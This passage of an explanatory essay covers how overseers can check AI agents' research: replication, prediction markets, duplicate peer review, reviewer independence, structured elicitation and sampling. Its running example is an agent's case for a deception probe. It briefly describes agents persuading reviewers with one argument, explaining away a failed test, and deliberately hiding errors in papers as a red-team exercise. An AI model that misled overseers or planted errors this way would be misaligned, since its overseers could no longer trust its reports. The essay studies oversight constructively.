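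An overseer who requires agents to hand over their data and code can run two checks with little effort. Repeating the analysis would expose a mistake in the calculation. Giving the data to analysts who haven't seen the agent's report would show whether the agent's conclusion depends on choices it made during the analysis.

### Bets on which findings would replicate

Before some of these replications finished, researchers predicted the results, many of them in *prediction markets*. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out only if a study replicates, so a price of 70 cents on the dollar implies a 70% chance. The results are among the best evidence in favour of experts. In the project by Camerer and colleagues, researchers' beliefs about the 21 experiments were strongly related to the outcomes. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four such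 projects, and the markets were right about 73% of the 103 findings.

Newer results are similar or somewhat weaker. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports that SCORE's markets correctly predicted the outcomes of 73% of 37 findings, and its discussion groups 68%. When one finding had replicated and another had not, both methods gave the first a higher chance about three-quarters of the time. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes. Traders expected 70% of the findings to replicate, but only 57% did. Markets in the four earlier projects had also overestimated the replication rate, by 14 percentage points on average.

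Experts can often tell a solid published result from a shaky one before anybody has checked it. Part of this skill may be reading the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. A p-value of 0.001 is therefore better evidence than one just under 0.05. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes a market whose opening prices depended only on the original p-values. Those prices correctly predicted whether a claim would replicate for 76% of 29 claims. The final prices, after trading, were correct for 69%, and always predicting success would have been correct for 66%. The drop from 76% to 69% is only two claims, but there is no sign that trading improved on the p-values alone.

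This clue isn't available before anyone has run the experiment. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, asked researchers to predict the results of 22 social science tests that applied established theories in new settings. Both the market and a survey were right half the time. With so few tests, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, so the researchers may have had some ability to predict the results. Still, the contrast with the 73% for published findings is what we would expect if experts judge existing evidence better than they predict how far it extends. To assess the agent's argument about the deception probe, the overseer has to predict how far the evidence extends, which is the harder task.

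The size of experts' advantage over other people is less clear. In an experiment that the COVID-19 paper cites, 233 people without research expertise judged 27 findings. They were right 59% of the time after reading a short description, and 67% of the time if they also saw how strong the statistical evidence was. That would put the markets' advantage between 6 and 14 percentage points, although the traders and the laypeople judged different sets of findings, and a market combines many opinions.

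### When two committees reviewed the same papers

Review is faster than replication and can cover work that nobody can repeat. But it adds another opinion rather than settling the question, so its value depends on what the second reviewer notices that the first missed.

The AI conference NeurIPS has twice tested how consistently reviewers judge the same papers. In 2014 its organisers sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper.

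The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on about 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23% figure includes these as agreements. Excluding them raises disagreement to about 27%.

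Many of the disagreements were mild. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior committee members who had handled the disputed papers to look at the other committee's reviews, and received replies about 99 papers. In 48% of the replies, the respondent considered the paper borderline. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the respondent thought the other committee had been right. However, for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite verdicts.

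The cases more useful to an overseer are those where one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that had done much the same thing. The organisers had decided to accept a paper if either committee did, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw". Under this rule they rejected four papers that the conference would have published if only the more favourable committee had read them. So a second review does catch errors, but the experiment can't show how many flaws both committees missed.

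The two sets of committees agreed even less about ethics. One set flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If a laboratory relies on somebody to flag safety problems, whether a problem is flagged may depend a great deal on who reads the report.

### Three reviewers and one flaw

Suppose that three reviewers read a report with a serious flaw, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

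$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027$$

or 2.7%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 30%, and the laboratory has paid three people for one opinion.

The laboratory also has to decide what to do when reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound reports. The table compares the results of letting a single objection stop a report with those of letting the majority decide.

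| Reviewers | Flawed reports accepted | Sound reports accepted | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 90% | 0.60 |
| Three independent, one objection stops it | 2.7% | 72.9% | 0.70 |
| Three independent, majority decides | 21.6% | 97.2% | 0.76 |
| Three who always err together | 30% | 90% | 0.60 |

A majority vote gives the best protection score but still lets through more than a fifth of the flawed reports, because two reviewers who missed the flaw will outvote the one who found it. For a report that a model is safe to release, a laboratory should probably let a single objection stop it, even though this will hold up a quarter of the sound reports. The laboratory can hold up fewer sound reports by asking the objector to point to the faulty step, which the others can then check.

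Real reviewers' errors are neither completely independent nor identical, but even a modest shared blind spot makes it much more likely that all of them will miss the same flaw. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of flaws. If their errors were independent, there would be a 2.7% chance that all three miss a given flaw. If instead 10% of flaws are invisible to all of them because of something they all believe, and they miss the rest independently, the chance rises to about 11%. With a hundred such reviewers it would still be 10%.

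AI reviewers are likely to share such blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents trained against the same reward model (a model that scores their answers during training) inherit its systematic biases. Three copies of one model may therefore be closer to the last row of the table than to the second, particularly if the agent that did the research is a fourth copy. Models from different developers should be more independent, though their training data also overlap. Human reviewers share assumptions too. If everyone in a field wrongly believes that a certain benchmark measures honesty, sending the paper to more of them won't reveal the mistake.

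Reviewers can also share an error because the same argument persuaded them. If they all start with the agent's report, a misleading summary can fool them all, even if they have nothing else in common. It would be safer to give some reviewers only the claim and the raw results, and see whether they reach the same conclusion as those who also read the argument.

The laboratory can roughly estimate how many flaws its reviewers have missed by comparing their lists. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws in a long report, a second finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If she also found 40% of all the flaws, the report has about 8/0.4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers notice the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If their lists are nearly identical, the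 report may have few other flaws, or the reviewers may think alike.

### Estimates before the discussion

When colleagues discuss an agent's argument, whoever speaks first or most confidently may sway the rest. Structured procedures are meant to limit this. In the *Delphi method*, which dates from the early years of the cold war, people give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The *IDEA protocol* ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion. Each person reads the material and privately writes down a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, with reasons. The group then sees everyone's answers and discusses them. Afterwards, each person privately writes a second set of estimates, which the organisers combine mathematically.

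*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) tested the protocol on research from the start of the pandemic. The participants were 98 people with experience judging research, mostly graduate students and working scientists, and 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates. They estimated the chance that each claim would replicate.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
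|---|---|---|
| Experienced participants | 64% | 61% |
| Beginners | 68% | 69% |

The beginners changed their estimates more than the experienced participants did, by about five percentage points, and were more likely to move in the right direction. But neither group clearly beat the 66% that someone would have got by always predicting success. The beginners also gave narrower ranges after talking, although they had become only slightly more accurate.

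This is a poor result for expertise, but the study tested only whether general research experience helps people predict replications. The experienced participants knew about research methods, not the particular topics, which included humour in Italy during lockdown and how severe COVID-19 was in older Mexican adults. The study can't show how alignment researchers would do on alignment research.

Even if the discussion doesn't improve the group's accuracy, the first estimates record what people thought beforehand. Suppose five researchers each put the chance that the probe will work on larger models at around 40%, and an hour later all say around 75%. The overseer can ask what changed their minds. If somebody mentioned an experiment the others hadn't known about, the change may be reasonable. If somebody just repeated the agent's argument particularly well, the overseer has five people persuaded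 by the same argument, which is much weaker evidence than five separate judgements.

For this to work, people have to write down their first estimates before reading the agent's case. Discussing research proposals seemed to help the safety researchers sort their opinions but did not raise overall agreement, so it would help a laboratory to keep both the first and the later estimates. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method as one way to improve human judgement on hard-to-supervise tasks, but they doubt it will be enough because they consider human judgement fundamentally limited.

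### What other people could check about the probe

The agent's case for continuing the deception probe starts from the finding that the probe did better on each larger model the team tried. Other people can test that finding by rerunning the code to look for mistakes, or by training new probes on the same models with transcripts from their own laboratory. If the probe only looked better on the larger models because some test examples had leaked into their training data, one of these checks would probably reveal it.

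Different groups have, in effect, already done part of this replication. Boxo and colleagues' deception probes and the later probes for statements a model believes to be false both did better on larger models. The two studies used different methods and targets, so they aren't close replications, but they make it less likely that the trend comes only from one team's setup.

None of this tests the claim that matters most to the overseer, that the probe will work on later, larger models. Even a perfect replication would show only that the trend is real for existing models, and she would still have to extrapolate to future ones. The forecasters in the study by Viganola and colleagues did no better than chance at that kind of extrapolation.

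People may also disagree about what the result means once the larger model arrives. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, no replication is exact, and calling a new study a replication of an old one is a theoretical commitment that both test the same claim. One of its examples is a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its president. A researcher repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

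Similarly, if the probe fails on the next model, the agent can say that the developer trained that model differently and the test was unfair, and it may be right. The overseer can have the agent state in advance which models and transcripts would make a fair test and what score would count as failure. The psychologists did much the same when they registered their plans and showed them to the original authors before collecting data.

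She may have to decide before any of these checks has finished. If the budget meeting is on Friday and the other laboratory needs a month, she could pay for one more month of work and decide when the results arrive. For the probe, this costs relatively little. Delaying the decision is much harder with a finished model that the company wants to release. The evidence is meant to show that release is safe, and waiting for problems to appear in use would defeat that purpose.

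### Checking the work of many agents

These checks take a lot of people. SCORE needed 865 researchers. In 2021, NeurIPS had more than 9,000 people on its programme committee for 9,122 submissions. Sending a tenth of the papers to a second committee added about 10% to the workload. If agents multiply the number of research reports while the number of reviewers stays the same, each report will get less attention, or most will get none.

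AI systems could do some of the checking. Benchmark scores suggest that they can already rerun published code and reproduce its results fairly reliably. This check depends more on what the code produces than on the system's opinion of the paper. AI systems have a weaker record at judging which findings will replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three systems designed to predict experts' assessments. They matched the spread of experts' judgements to a modest degree but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* describes a contest for such systems. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat the score for answering 50% every time. In the second, the best model from each of 15 teams beat it, so the systems may be improving.

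An agent that repeats another agent's experiment also has to decide which details matter. If both agents run on the same model, the second may make the same questionable choice as the first and get the same wrong answer. The second result would then look like independent confirmation of the first. A laboratory can reduce this risk by using a different developer's model for the replication and having a person compare the two designs.

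Two recent checks on AI-written research were not fully independent. The specialists who rejected the Claude agents' two papers were co-authors of the study. In the weak-to-strong project, the team that ran the agents also tested one of the agents' methods on a larger model.

When there is too much work to check in full, the overseer can check a random sample. Suppose agents have produced 1,000 results and she has a random 30 of them replicated. If all 30 hold up, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the 1,000 would fail. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick a few key papers for people to examine, and note that this means trusting the agent's judgement about which papers are important.

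Replicating a random sample of experiments provides little information about a single crucial result. If a safety assessment depends mainly on one experiment, a low average error rate across the others doesn't make that experiment right, and somebody should replicate it even if it isn't in the sample. Replication also can't detect some mistakes, such as a benchmark that measures the wrong thing every time anyone runs it.

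A laboratory could measure how often reviewers miss such mistakes by planting some. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI assistance. When medical journals ran similar tests with single papers, their reviewers missed most of the planted errors. A test on a whole collection could also include an assumption shared by several papers, which someone reviewing only one of them would have little chance of noticing.
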